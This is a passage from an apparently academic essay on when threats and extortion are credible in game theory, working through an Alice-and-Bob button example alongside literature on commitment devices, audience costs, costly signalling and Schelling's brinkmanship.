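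Bob's counterthreat has the same weakness as Alice's threat, because his money would already be gone by the time he used it, and pressing would cost him another 1,000 dollars. If Alice thinks there is an even chance that he would retaliate, her expected cost is 1,500 dollars and she needs a *q* of 0.6. Baumann suspects that people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion.

He also applies the ratios to the Cold War, when it would have made little sense for either side to demand money under threat of a nuclear bomb. He attributes this to a small *r*₁ and calls *t* large, but a large *t* is inconsistent with his treatment of counterthreats. If retaliation counts as harm to the threatener, it lowers *t* as well, and two sides that can destroy each other have a *t* of roughly 1.

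### What it means for credibility to depend on payoffs

The thresholds partly answer Baumann's open question of how credibility depends on payoffs. A threat with a small critical risk needs little credibility to work, which is easy to confuse with being highly credible. Doubling *h* halves the *p* at which Bob should pay, but it gives him no reason to raise his estimate of *p*. If he is certain that Alice cares only about money, *p* is zero and he won't pay however large *h* is.

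Payoffs affect *p* itself when Bob is unsure what Alice wants. Suppose he thinks punishing a refusal would give her satisfaction worth anything from 0 to 600 dollars, with every amount equally likely. She presses if the satisfaction is worth more than her cost. At a cost of 500 dollars, *p* is 100/600, or 0.17, and Bob pays. At a cost of 550 dollars, *p* is 50/600, or 0.08, and he refuses. The cost *k* therefore lowers credibility to the extent that it exceeds what the target thinks the threatener might gain from acting. Consistent with this, people punished less often as the price rose in experiments by Dufwenberg and colleagues.

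A change of 50 dollars was enough to reverse Bob's decision here. Carlson and Dacey (2008), in *The Sensitivity of Critical Risk Values to Small Changes*, studied deterrence games using prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. They report that very small changes in the assumed value of the status quo could similarly change whether the challenger made a threat. An analyst with only rough estimates of what the parties want should be wary of a confident answer from any of these formulas.

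### Whether the threat must hurt the target more

Slantchev uses a stylized game about the Cuban missile crisis to reject the "hurt-more criterion", his name for the common claim that a threat can't be credible if it would hurt the threatener more than the target. Baumann's condition on *t* is a version of this criterion, and so is the comparison that Schelling criticized in Luce and Raiffa.

The United States blockades Cuba, and the Soviet Union decides whether to run the blockade. If it does, the United States fights or backs down. The payoffs make war twice as bad for the Americans as for the Soviets.

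| Outcome | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Soviets respect the blockade | 2 | −2 |
| Soviets run it, Americans back down | −15 | 5 |
| Soviets run it, Americans fight | −10 | −5 |

If the Soviets run the blockade, the Americans prefer fighting (−10) to backing down (−15). The Soviets foresee this, so they expect −5 from running the blockade and −2 from respecting it, and they respect it. They never compare their own losses in a war with the American losses.

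The result still holds if the Soviets are unsure whether the Americans would fight. If *p* is the probability that they would, running the blockade gives the Soviets an expected payoff of 5(1 − *p*) − 5*p*. This is worse than the −2 they get by not running it once *p* exceeds 0.7. The American payoff from war matters relative to the other American options. Changing it to −14 would not move the threshold, but at −16 the Americans would rather back down, and Soviet leaders who knew this would run the blockade.

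Slantchev's argument succeeds against the criterion, but it doesn't make Alice's threat credible. The Americans in his example have a strong reason to fight because they would lose 15 by backing down, whereas Alice would lose nothing. The criterion probably seems right because an act that greatly harms the threatener is usually also worse for it than backing down. Bob is right to doubt the threat in such cases, but his own losses are not the reason.

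### Worth making, believed, carried out

Alice's threat is worth making if her expected gain is positive, Bob believes it to degree *p*, and whether she would carry it out depends on what she prefers once he has refused. No one of these determines the other two.

Suppose that Alice is bluffing and Bob puts *p* at 0.3. He pays, although she would never have pressed. Now suppose that she is serious and thinks there is a 50% chance that he will pay. Her expected gain is half of 1,000 minus half of 500, or 250 dollars, so the threat is worth making. But Bob puts *p* at 0.05 and refuses. She carries out the threat, which costs her 500 dollars and him 10,000, even though both calculated correctly. Finally, if a serious Alice demands only 10 dollars and is 95% sure that Bob will pay, she should not make the threat, because she would lose about 15 dollars on average.

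Much disagreement about credibility comes from people answering different questions. Zagare's definition concerns whether the threatener would carry out the threat. Ellsberg was interested in how plausible the victim finds it. Baumann's ratios mainly concern whether the threat is worth making and how little the victim has to believe it for it to work.

### Words and costly signals

Alice would like to raise *p*, and the easiest way to try is to tell Bob she is serious. Suppose he starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that she is the kind of person who would press after a refusal, and a 95% chance that she is a bluffer who never would. Both kinds want his money, so both would say "I will press", and he learns nothing from hearing it about which kind she is. His *p* stays at 0.05 and he refuses.

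Now suppose that Alice leaves 200 dollars with a neighbour, who will keep the money only if Bob refuses and Alice then fails to press. A serious Alice risks nothing. A bluffer loses the 200 dollars if Bob refuses, because she would still rather lose it than spend 500 on pressing. Suppose Bob expects every serious Alice, but only a quarter of bluffers, to leave the deposit. Out of 1,000 Alices, all 50 serious ones leave it, and so do about 238 of the 950 bluffers. If Bob sees the deposit, he should raise *p* to 50/288, or 0.17. That is above his critical risk, so he pays.

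This applies *Bayes' rule*, under which how far evidence should move a belief depends on how much more often you would see it if the belief were true than if it were false. The deposit is four times as likely from a serious Alice as from a bluffer. Any ratio above about 2.1 would have raised Bob's estimate from 0.05 to more than 0.1. Baumann points out more generally that agents want to look determined whatever they plan to do, so a rational observer should respond only to the strength of the signal.

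But if Bob always paid when he saw a deposit, no bluffer would ever lose hers, so all of them would leave one and the deposit would no longer help him tell who was bluffing. In equilibrium, about 47% of bluffers leave a deposit. Bob's *p* after seeing it is then 0.1, which makes him indifferent between paying and refusing, and he pays one time in six, often enough for bluffers to break even. A deposit of this size helps Alice somewhat, but it can't make Bob pay every time.

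To make a threat more credible, a signal must also hurt bluffers more than people who mean the threat. If Alice burned 200 dollars in front of Bob, she would lose the same amount whether or not she was bluffing, and she would gain as much from his payment either way. A leader's public threat may meet this condition if voters punish leaders for backing down. Political scientists call this penalty an *audience cost*.

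Moving troops is a costly signal of a different kind, because it also prepares for the fight. Slantchev finds that military moves can show an opponent that a state intends to fight, and can make war less likely than other means of coercion would. But these moves tend to be expensive, and token ones are not enough, so some leaders may decide that fighting is easier than mobilizing enough to make the other side give in.

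Words alone can still be informative if some speakers would rather not be believed. In the button game, Bob can only pay or refuse, so a bluffer loses nothing by talking. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models crises in which a threatened state can respond in other ways, such as finding new allies, building arms or striking first. Statements alone can then change what states believe about each other's intentions, because a state that cares little about its demand has reason not to make a threat that may drive the other side to arm itself.

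A second issue can have the same effect. Trager (2011), in *Multidimensional Diplomacy*, finds that costless statements can change beliefs dramatically when two states bargain over two issues, but not when they bargain over one. Suppose Alice wants either Bob's money or his parking space, and he might give up one but not both. If she insists on the money, she gives up a chance at the space, so her choice reveals something about what she values. In Trager's model, a threat over one issue is most convincing if the target seems highly determined on that issue and not too weak on the other, because a state has little reason to press an opponent where it is least likely to yield unless it cares a lot about that issue.

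### Measuring what people believe

Researchers have used survey experiments to try to measure *p*, or something close to it, by asking people what they expect. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) gave a nationally representative sample of Americans an imaginary dispute in which China makes a demand of the United States. They varied China's power and its reputation for restraint, and asked whether China would contest the American military presence if the United States rejected the demand. Describing China as more powerful raised the average answer by 0.40 to 0.45 points, depending on the statistical model, or about five to seven times the standard error. China's reputation for restraint made no detectable difference to this answer. Power probably reduces what the threatener loses by fighting, so the result fits the idea that a lower *k* raises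 *p*. But power also increases the harm a threatener can do, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Lupton's *Threat Construction and Coercive Credibility*, published in *Security Studies* in 2024, looks at how leaders phrase threats. It uses a *conjoint* design, in which respondents judge scenarios that differ in several features at once, so that the researcher can estimate the effect of each. Lupton varied how specific and how severe the threat was, whether the leader made it publicly or privately, and how the leader justified it. Respondents found more precise threats more credible, and threats justified by appeals to reputation less credible. Lupton found very little evidence that it mattered whether a threat was public or private, which is a problem for theories that assume leaders lose more by abandoning a public threat. The seriousness of the event that set off the crisis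 also affected respondents' answers.

Precision may have its effect because everyone can see whether a leader has carried out a specific threat, while a vague one is easy to abandon quietly. An appeal to reputation may suggest that the leader has no better reason to act. However, these experiments measure the beliefs of onlookers who have nothing at stake, and greater perceived credibility changes a target's behavior only if it raises *p* above the critical risk.

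Bob may not even have a definite *p*. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, and they also prefer the first urn when betting on black. No single probability of red in the second urn fits both preferences. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that reasonable people deliberately choose this way, and that in such situations you can't infer meaningful probabilities from their choices. Bob might be able to say only that *p* is between 0.01 and 0.15. If he goes by the midpoint, 0.08, he refuses, but if he guards against the worst case, 0.15, he pays. Alice might therefore do better to keep him uncertain than to give him evidence that lets him settle on a low number.

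## Commitment by the threatener

So far, Alice's options and payoffs have stayed the same after she made the threat, but she may be able to change them before she decides whether to carry it out. A *commitment* is a step taken beforehand that removes the option of backing down or makes it worse for the threatener. With the right commitment, pressing the button becomes Alice's best or only choice after a refusal, so her threat becomes credible when it wasn't before.

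Ellsberg described four techniques for making a threat plausible. Two are commitments, in which the threatener binds itself irrevocably or puts up a forfeit that it will lose by backing down. A third is to appear irrational, though Ellsberg noted that Hitler did not have to pretend. The fourth is to leave the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener, as when Bob couldn't tell how much satisfaction Alice would get from punishing him. These last two techniques can raise Bob's *p* even if Alice would back down.

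### Giving up the choice

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) is the source of most of the standard devices, and argues that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. The simplest device is to destroy one's alternative to carrying out the threat. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so it will certainly fight if the enemy attacks. Schelling's modern example is Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, who moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island near the Communist mainland. They could hardly have left under fire, so an attack would have forced them to fight and probably forced the United States to help them.

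Alice could attach a timer that presses the button at noon unless 1,000 dollars has arrived, and then throw away the key. The timer has to stop if Bob pays, because otherwise he would have no reason to pay. She therefore needs a *conditional* commitment, one that makes her act depend on whether he pays.

A threatener can also hand the decision to someone with different incentives. An insurance company's threat to sue over a car accident is more convincing than a private driver's, because the company has to protect its reputation in later cases. Schelling's ideal agent has a salary that depends on carrying out the threat and suffers none of the further harm from doing so. Some French commentators similarly wanted the law to put their country's nuclear force beyond civilian control, because civilians might have hesitated to order a strike on the Soviet Union that would have exposed France to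 destruction.

An agent is less useful if the threatener can call at the last minute with new instructions, so cutting communication may help. A messenger with a final offer and no time to report back can't accept less. In Schelling's analysis, being out of reach also prevents the other side from deterring the threatener by announcing its own commitment. But if Alice sets the timer and boards a plane, she also can't find out that Bob never got her message, or that he has no money.

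Public pledges put the speaker's standing at risk. Union officials may tell their members that the firm can afford a wage of $2 and that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less. If the firm then offers $1.60, the officials can't accept without risking their jobs. The pledge works only if the members can see both the demand and the final settlement, so an employer may insist on secret talks. Schelling thought it was hard to commit firmly to an odd figure like $2.07, and easier to commit to a round number or a principle such as profit sharing.

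### Putting up a forfeit

In another of Schelling's examples, a buyer would pay up to 20,000 dollars for a house but wants it for 16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than 16,000, and he loses 5,000 if he pays more. Buying at 17,000 would now cost him 22,000 in total, which is above his limit, so he is telling the truth when he says he won't pay that price.

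Suppose Alice signs a similar contract, under which she gives a third party a bond of *b* dollars if Bob refuses and she doesn't press. After a refusal, pressing costs her 500 and backing down costs her *b*. She therefore presses if

*b* > *k*,

that is, if the bond is more than 500 dollars. She can no longer bluff for nothing, however, so she now needs the one-in-three chance of payment that applies to a threatener who is bound to press.

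Suppose that the third party may not find out that Alice backed down, or may not bother to collect the bond. If the chance of collection is *c*, backing down costs Alice *c* × *b* on average, and she presses only if *c* is above *k*/*b*. With a bond of 2,000 dollars, *c* has to be above 0.25. If both of them know that *c* is 0.2, backing down would cost Alice only 400 dollars on average, so Bob can safely refuse.

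Bob may have no idea how likely collection is, though Alice knows. The last column of the table gives his *p* if he treats every value of *c* from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

| Bond | Chance of collection above which Alice presses | Bob's *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 600 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Because the target's critical risk is 0.1, a bond of about 560 dollars is enough to make him pay. So a poorly enforced forfeit can still work on a target with a lot to lose, even though Alice would usually back down.

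The more serious weakness is that the people involved can cancel the contract. Schelling noticed that the seller of the house could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from his bet. If Bob refuses and Alice presses, the holder of her bond gets nothing. The holder should therefore be glad to accept 100 dollars from her to cancel the contract, and she would rather lose 100 than 500. Bob would contribute too, and he comes out ahead by refusing if his share is less than the 1,000 dollars she demanded. If he foresees that the contract will be cancelled, the bond doesn't frighten him.

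Alice can make cancellation harder by choosing a holder whom nobody can reach in time, or by dividing the bond among many people. If ten people each held 200 dollars of it, eight would have to release her before backing down became cheaper than pressing. Schelling also imagined firms that buy such contracts and prosper only if they never renegotiate.

Even without a contract to tear up, both sides will look for a way out once a threat has failed. If Alice has staked her reputation on pressing "if Bob is uncooperative", they can agree that he was cooperative after all. Schelling therefore advised threateners to leave as little room for judgment as possible by tying threats to acts that everyone can see, such as carrying a weapon rather than intending to use it, even if those acts matter little in themselves. He thought that when deterrence fails, it is usually because someone saw a loophole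 the threatener hadn't closed.

### Contracts that carry themselves out

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls) that moves money automatically when its conditions are met. If nobody can cancel it, there is no bondholder to bribe. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025), in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, mention that artificial agents could use smart contracts to make credible commitments, and warn that these contracts could make extortion easier.

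The extortionist demands a fee from one player and promises, if that player declines, to reward somebody else for doing something the player will dislike, rather than threatening to hurt anyone directly. For example, Bob's shop earns 10,000 dollars a month, but would earn 6,000 if Carol opened a shop next door. Carol makes 5,000 where she is and would make 4,500 next to Bob, so she stays away. Alice tells Bob that unless he pays her 1,000 dollars, she will give Carol 600 to move. With the reward, Carol would make 5,100 by moving, and any reward above 500 would be enough to move her. Bob would lose 4,000 if she moved, so he should pay any fee below that if he believes Alice.

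The same credibility problem arises here, because once Bob has declined, Alice would rather keep her 600 dollars than carry out the threat. Ramírez and colleagues therefore require that the threat be binding and that everybody know it is. They also consider only games with a single stable outcome in pure strategies (those without randomizing), both before and after the reward, so that the target can tell what declining will lead to.

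Smart contracts suit payments because the program can check a transfer on its own ledger. It can't check whether Carol has opened a shop or Alice has pressed a physical button. Somebody has to report these events, and Alice or Bob could bribe that person instead of a bondholder.

### Paying for violence in advance

Criminal gangs can't enforce a contract in court, but they can make their threats more credible by spending money, before they make any demands, on things that lower the cost of punishing, such as weapons or men on retainer. The spending has to lower that cost, because money already spent doesn't by itself make violence more attractive later. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) describes this as committing to punishment by sinking costs in advance, and credits the idea to an earlier model of extortion.

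*Credible threats in extortion* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 1997) models a gang that decides how much to invest up front, while its potential victims are uncertain what it chose. With few victims, the only equilibrium has no extortion. As the number of victims becomes large, that equilibrium disappears, and all the remaining ones involve extortion and an expected loss from violence.

A much simpler game gives the same pattern. Suppose that for 3,000 dollars Alice can secretly buy a machine that ruins anyone who refuses her, at no further cost. Without it she can't hurt anybody. She visits her victims one at a time and demands 1,000 dollars from each. Everyone hears what happened to the earlier victims.

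If the victims all believe that Alice has no machine, they all refuse. She could prove them wrong by buying one. The first victim would refuse and lose everything, and the others would then pay. With three victims she would collect 2,000 dollars, which doesn't cover the machine, so she doesn't buy it and the victims are right to refuse. With eleven victims she would collect 10,000 dollars, which is more than the machine costs, so universal refusal is no longer an equilibrium.

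But Alice can't always buy the machine either. If the victims were sure she had it, they would all pay without testing her, so she could skip buying it and save the 3,000 dollars. In one equilibrium with eleven victims, she buys it one time in ten. The first victim then faces his critical risk of 0.1, and he refuses three times in ten. If he pays, the rest pay too. If he refuses, having the machine earns her an extra 10,000 dollars, so its average return is 3,000 dollars, the same as its cost. In 3% of cases he refuses when she has the machine, and she ruins him, although neither has miscalculated.

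This helps to explain why extortion produces any violence if both sides are rational, which simpler models leave open. *The market for extortions*, a later study of organized crime, likewise credits Konrad and Skaperdas with explaining destruction and refusals to pay. In the toy game, the violence comes from secrecy. If the victims could inspect the machine, all eleven would pay and nobody would get hurt. Alice would make 8,000 dollars after paying for the machine, compared with an average of 7,700 when she hides it. However, a real gang may have to hide its weapons from the police, and a victim who sees a gun still doesn't know whether the gang will use it.

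### Voters as holders of the bond

James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) set out the standard theory of audience costs, the penalties that voters impose on leaders who back down. In his model, two governments in a public dispute can attack, back down or let the crisis continue, and the penalty for backing down grows as the crisis goes on. If it goes on long enough, the penalty becomes so large that neither side will back down. A government whose penalty grows faster than its opponent's is less likely to back down first, and Fearon suggested that democracies have this advantage.

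Such audience costs are a penalty for backing down that the leader doesn't have to arrange and can't easily cancel. They don't have to exceed the total losses from war to make the threat credible, because once the target refuses, the leader only has to prefer fighting to backing down and suffering the penalty.

Michael Tomz (2007) tested for the penalty in survey experiments in which Americans read about a country that invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out from the start, and in others he threatened to stop the invasion and then backed down. Respondents disapproved more of the president who had made an empty threat, and the penalty grew with the level of escalation before he backed down. This is fairly good evidence that people penalize an empty threat when a researcher has just told them about both the threat and the retreat, which is like setting *c* to 1 in the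 bond example.

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) examined historical crises and thought leaders faced only a small domestic penalty for making empty threats. They found that leaders usually avoid clear public commitments because they want room to manoeuvre. Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches earlier words, and foreign governments may not understand the domestic penalty. Marc Trachtenberg (2012) also found little sign of such penalties, known as audience costs, in a set of great-power crises.

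The historical record is also biased, as Kenneth Schultz pointed out in 2001. Leaders who expect a heavy penalty for backing down will avoid threats they might have to abandon, so the largest penalties may never appear in the record. But this doesn't show that leaders commonly use audience costs to commit themselves, since Snyder and Borghard's evidence is that they commonly avoid doing so.

In later experiments, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) found that respondents punished a president less for backing down if he said that new information had changed his mind. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016) separated disapproval of backing down from disapproval of having threatened force at all, and found that disapproval of the threat made up a substantial part of what earlier studies had measured. That part can't commit a leader to carrying out the threat, because it comes from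 making the threat and fighting doesn't remove it.

### Anger and apparent madness

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1987) proposed that emotions can guarantee threats and promises. If anger makes an injured person retaliate even at a loss, anyone who knows this will be careful not to provoke it. Robert Frank developed a similar account in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In one of his examples, a man could steal a briefcase worth 200 dollars from an owner who would lose 300 dollars in earnings by going to court. If the thief expects the owner to act rationally and let the matter go, he takes the briefcase. If the owner is known to have a temper that would drive him to court anyway, the thief may leave the briefcase alone, and the owner never has to go to court.

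Dufwenberg and colleagues put anger in the payoff formula, which changed what Alice wanted. Hirshleifer and Frank add that a disposition one can't switch off at will can be useful. Its usefulness depends on whether other people can recognize it, so Frank emphasized blushing, tone of voice and facial expressions, which are hard to fake.

Experiments on negotiation give this some support. Marwan Sinaceur and Larissa Tiedens (2006) found that people with poor alternatives to a deal conceded more to an angry opponent. Stéphane Côté and colleagues (2013) found that negotiators who faked anger faced higher demands, because their opponents trusted them less. Both studies concern ordinary bargaining, where the angry party's alternative is usually to walk away, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone would press a button like Alice's.

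Governments have also tried to look dangerous. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would fly automatically, and his colleagues repeated the word "automatically". During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy declared that a nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere would require a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union. This was hard to reconcile with his own policy of fitting the response to the provocation. Schelling still thought it "not entirely incredible", because announcing such a policy in a crisis must have made all-out war after a single explosion somewhat more likely. But he doubted that a government with a duty to appear responsible could keep acting impulsive for long.

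The record since then is mixed. In October 1969 Richard Nixon ordered a secret nuclear alert, hoping that Soviet leaders would think him reckless enough to escalate in Vietnam and would press the North Vietnamese to settle. The alert brought no visible concession. Roseanne McManus (2021) measured leaders' reputations for madness from press coverage and found that such a reputation hurt general deterrence and sometimes hurt in crises, though it helped under certain conditions. Joshua Schwartz (2023) found in survey experiments that seeming mad could make a leader's threat more credible to foreigners but reduced the leader's support at home.

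One likely reason for the poor results is that a mad threatener is also less predictable after the target gives in. Suppose Bob thinks a mad Alice would press with probability 0.3 if he refused and 0.25 if he paid. Refusing costs him 3,000 dollars on average. If he pays, he gives up 1,000 dollars and still has a one-in-four chance of losing his remaining 9,000, for an average total loss of 3,250. He therefore refuses, although his *p* is three times his usual critical risk.

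### Whether the target can see it

Bob can't respond to a bond that he doesn't know about, and even a small doubt can matter. Kyle Bagwell's *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) studies games in which one player moves first and the other sees the move with a small chance of error. It shows that in equilibria where neither player randomizes, the first mover can lose the whole advantage of committing.

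To see why, suppose that Alice must pay a 10-dollar fee to arrange a bond large enough to make her press. Bob gets a report on whether she has one, and the report is right 99% of the time. There is no equilibrium in which she always arranges the bond and he pays. If Bob were sure that she always arranged it, he would treat a report of "no bond" as an error and pay anyway, so Alice could skip the bond and save the fee. If he is sure that she never arranges one, he treats a report of "bond" as an error and refuses to pay, so she has no reason to arrange it. Of these two outcomes, only the one with no bond and no payment is an equilibrium.

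Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens (1997) objected that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out randomized choices, and that when errors are small there is also an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. In one such equilibrium, Alice arranges the bond about 92% of the time. Bob always pays when the report is "bond" and pays 99% of the time when it is "no bond". Her average gain is about 990 dollars, almost what it would be if he could see the bond directly. Bagwell's result is therefore better read as a warning that imperfect evidence won't change Bob's mind if he is already certain whether Alice is committed, though it can influence him if he has some doubt.

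### Committing first, and committing at the same time

*Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) studies players who make binding commitments one after another. It uses "extortion" more broadly than ordinary speech does, to mean any set of commitments in which each player does the best it can given what earlier players have committed to.

In rock-paper-scissors, committing first to a fixed move puts a player at a severe disadvantage, but committing first to a rule such as "paper if you play rock, scissors if you play paper, rock if you play scissors" is an advantage. Harrenstein and colleagues prove that with such conditional commitments, going first never hurts in a two-player game, though it can with three players. In one of their examples, two players want exactly the same outcomes. If one of them commits first, the third player can exploit this and leave both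 with a payoff of 1. If that player instead commits last and the partner commits first, the partner can make an effective threat and both get 2.

These results assume that nobody can break a commitment. The bond that was only sometimes collected still left Bob with a *p* well above what was needed to make him pay, so Harrenstein and colleagues go too far when they suggest that the mere possibility of violation may fatally undermine credibility.

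Their analysis also assumes that the players commit in a fixed order, because otherwise their commitments could be incompatible. For example, if one player commits to copying the other's choice while the other commits to doing the opposite, no pair of choices satisfies both rules. Programs that can read each other's code offer another way to handle such conflicts. Even simple commitments can conflict, as in this game from the same paper, where the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

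| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 1, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Row plays bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Row does better by playing top whatever Column does, so Column expects top and plays left, and Row gets 1. If Row can convince Column that it is bound to play bottom, Column switches to right and Row gets 2. Column would like to bind itself to left, because Row's best reply is then top, which gives Column 3. If each binds itself before hearing from the other, they play bottom and left and both get nothing.

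Schelling illustrated the same danger with two people who bargain by post and whose offers become final when signed. The person whose letter arrives first wins, unless the other has already signed and posted an incompatible offer. In the button game, Alice may set her timer and throw away the key on the same morning that Bob puts his money where he can't reach it before noon.

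## Threats carried out by chance or in small steps

If a timer is certain to press the button, every misunderstanding costs Alice 500 dollars and Bob 10,000. Alice could instead attach the button to a roulette wheel that has a one in eight chance of pressing it if Bob refuses. Bob should still pay, because an eighth of 10,000 dollars is 1,250, which is more than she is asking for. If he refuses anyway, the spin costs her 62.50 dollars on average instead of 500. If she is bound to spin after a refusal, the threat is worth making when the chance that he will pay is above about 6%, compared with one in three for the timer.

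Schelling calls this a *fractional threat*. As with the size of the harm, the best fraction is the smallest one that still makes the target comply, which for Bob is just above his critical risk of 0.1. Destroying an eighth of Bob's money for certain would work just as well if Alice's cost shrank in proportion.

The wheel makes a failed threat less damaging, but it doesn't give Alice a reason to spin once Bob has refused. Something else has to make her take the risk.

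### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's solution is for the threatener to choose how much risk to create and leave the disaster itself to events that nobody fully controls. For example, one of two people in a rowing boat says he will tip it over and drown them both unless the other rows, but the other doesn't believe him. He can instead rock the boat hard enough that it might tip over, which gives the other more reason to row and doesn't require him to decide to drown anyone.

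Schelling defined *brinkmanship*, a word already in use (Arms Control Wonk, *Thomas Schelling*, 2017), as deliberately creating a recognizable risk of war that one does not completely control. He pictured the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm, with two adversaries roped together on it. One of them may fall and drag the other with him, despite his best efforts to stay up. If the brink were the sharp edge of a cliff, he would have to threaten to jump, and the other could doubt that he would.

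A limited war between nuclear powers can work as a threat because a false alarm or a misread move could turn it into a general war, even if both governments want to keep the fighting small. Schelling therefore thought that Western troops in Europe could deter a Soviet attack even if they were likely to lose the local battle. To raise the risk of general war, a government has to do something that leaves everyone less sure that the fighting will stay limited. It can't just declare that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today.

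Schelling distinguished threats left to chance from keeping an opponent guessing about one's intentions. If Alice says she may or may not press the button, she admits the choice is still hers, and Bob can guess which way she will choose. Ellsberg's technique of leaving the target unsure what the threatener would want fails if Bob is certain that Alice cares only about money. But if Alice rocks a boat they are both in, it may tip over even though neither of them wants to drown.

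Schelling's ideal device is a black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day until the target complies, and the threatener can't switch it off. Suppose Alice's box has a 5% chance of pressing the button each day, and Bob needs three days to raise the money. Every extra day of delay would cost him 450 dollars on average, so he pays as soon as he can. There is a 14% chance that the box presses the button before he pays, and Alice's average gain is about 786 dollars. If the daily chance were 50%, the box would press the button before he could pay seven times out of eight, and she would lose about 312 dollars on average. When the risk begins as soon as the threatener makes the threat, setting it too high can leave the threatener worse off.

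The box is still a commitment, because if Alice could switch it off, she would do so before the first spin. Governments have no such box, so chance in a real crisis has to come from how people and armies behave. Schelling argued that a hurried decision can depend on who is in the room, which studies are ready and who has delegated authority. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, concedes that this work was mainly theoretical, but thinks that later research on accidents and the control of nuclear forces supplied much of the missing evidence.

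One difficulty is that somebody usually still has to give the last order. If that person is rational and war is the worst outcome, they will never give it, and the target has nothing to fear. McDermott responds that the chance comes from the leaders themselves, who differ in their tolerance for risk, emotional self-control and resilience. That makes the danger more plausible, but it also brings back uncertainty about what the threatener will choose, which Schelling had tried to do without.

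Opinions differ on how much the idea still matters. According to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, an exchange among security scholars, it lasted after the Cold War mostly because it was already there. But *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) describes Russia's strategy in that war as a weak approximation of it, and Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* builds it into a formal model of arming. In this model, conventional forces affect who is winning and also how long a war lasts, and so how likely it is to turn nuclear by accident.

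### Powell's two versions

Powell starts from two states that can each destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so neither can credibly threaten to deliberately launch all its weapons. He describes two broad ways around this problem. In one, states take steps that raise the risk of events going out of control. In the other, which received much less attention, a state deliberately inflicts a limited punishment and holds back the rest of its weapons.

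Schelling illustrates limited punishment with the example of destroying one Russian city a day until Soviet troops leave a country they have invaded. Each strike would also make general war more likely, so punishing in small steps and leaving the outcome to chance overlap in practice.

Small punishments have an advantage over a single large one because the threatener can carry out the first few to show that the rest will follow. In Schelling's example, a country that receives foreign aid may not believe a threat to cut it off entirely, because doing so would be so painful for both sides, but a threat to make a small cut for each misuse of funds is easy to believe. This works best when the offence also consists of small acts. If the threatener has only one large punishment, the target can divide its offence into a series of acts that are each too minor to trigger it.

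For the version that relies on losing control, Powell defines a state's *resolve* as the greatest risk of disaster that it is willing to run in order to prevail. It rises with the value of winning and the pain of giving way, and falls as the disaster gets worse. In the button example,

resolve = (winning − giving way) / (winning − disaster).

Alice has 11,000 dollars if she wins, 10,000 if she gives way and 9,500 if the button goes off, so her resolve is 1,000/1,500, or two thirds. Bob has 10,000 dollars if he wins, 9,000 if he gives way and nothing if the button goes off, so his resolve is 1,000/10,000, or 0.1, the same as his critical risk.

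If both knew these figures, there would be no crisis. Bob would see that Alice could keep raising the risk long after he had to stop, so he would do better to give way before she created any. Powell concludes that brinkmanship crises happen only when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. Because both sides run the same risk in brinkmanship, it matters which has more to lose relative to what is at stake. Schelling had dismissed such comparisons between the two sides for threats that the target already believes.

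Critics have objected that real leaders are cautious. Richard Betts described Schelling's strategy as one of maximizing risk, and Marc Trachtenberg took it to imply that statesmen would be eager to outbid each other. Powell replies that a state can hate raising the risk but hate backing down more. He thinks Trachtenberg's findings on the Cuban missile crisis fit this account. American officials believed that war could come without anyone deliberately starting it, accepted some risk of that, and used the risk to limit Soviet options.

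### Gambling to protect a stream of payments

Suppose there is no black box and Alice can stop at any time. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) gives a reason for her to gamble anyway. In its model, the victim pays continuously and the aggressor can act at any moment. To fit the example to this model, suppose Alice wants 1,000 dollars every month. If the button goes off, payments stop for good, and from then on she loses 500 dollars a month and Bob loses 10,000.

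If Alice can only press or not press, she still gets nothing, because pressing after a missed payment would only cost her money. Shavell and Spier had already found this result.

Suppose Alice can take a visible action that sets off the button with probability *p* and otherwise changes nothing. Schwarz and Sonin compare this to a film gangster who shoots at the ground under someone's feet. The following strategies then form a subgame perfect equilibrium. Bob pays, and Alice leaves him alone. If he stops paying, she takes the risky action at short intervals until he resumes. If she ever fails to respond to a missed payment, he stops paying for good.

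After a missed payment, Alice gets nothing from then on if she does nothing. If she gambles, she loses 500 a month with probability *p* and collects 1,000 a month again with probability 1 − *p*. The gamble has to be at least as good as receiving nothing:

(1 − *p*) × 1,000 − *p* × 500 ≥ 0,

so *p* can't exceed two thirds. That is the same number as her resolve, because in both cases she is risking a loss of 500 for a gain of 1,000.

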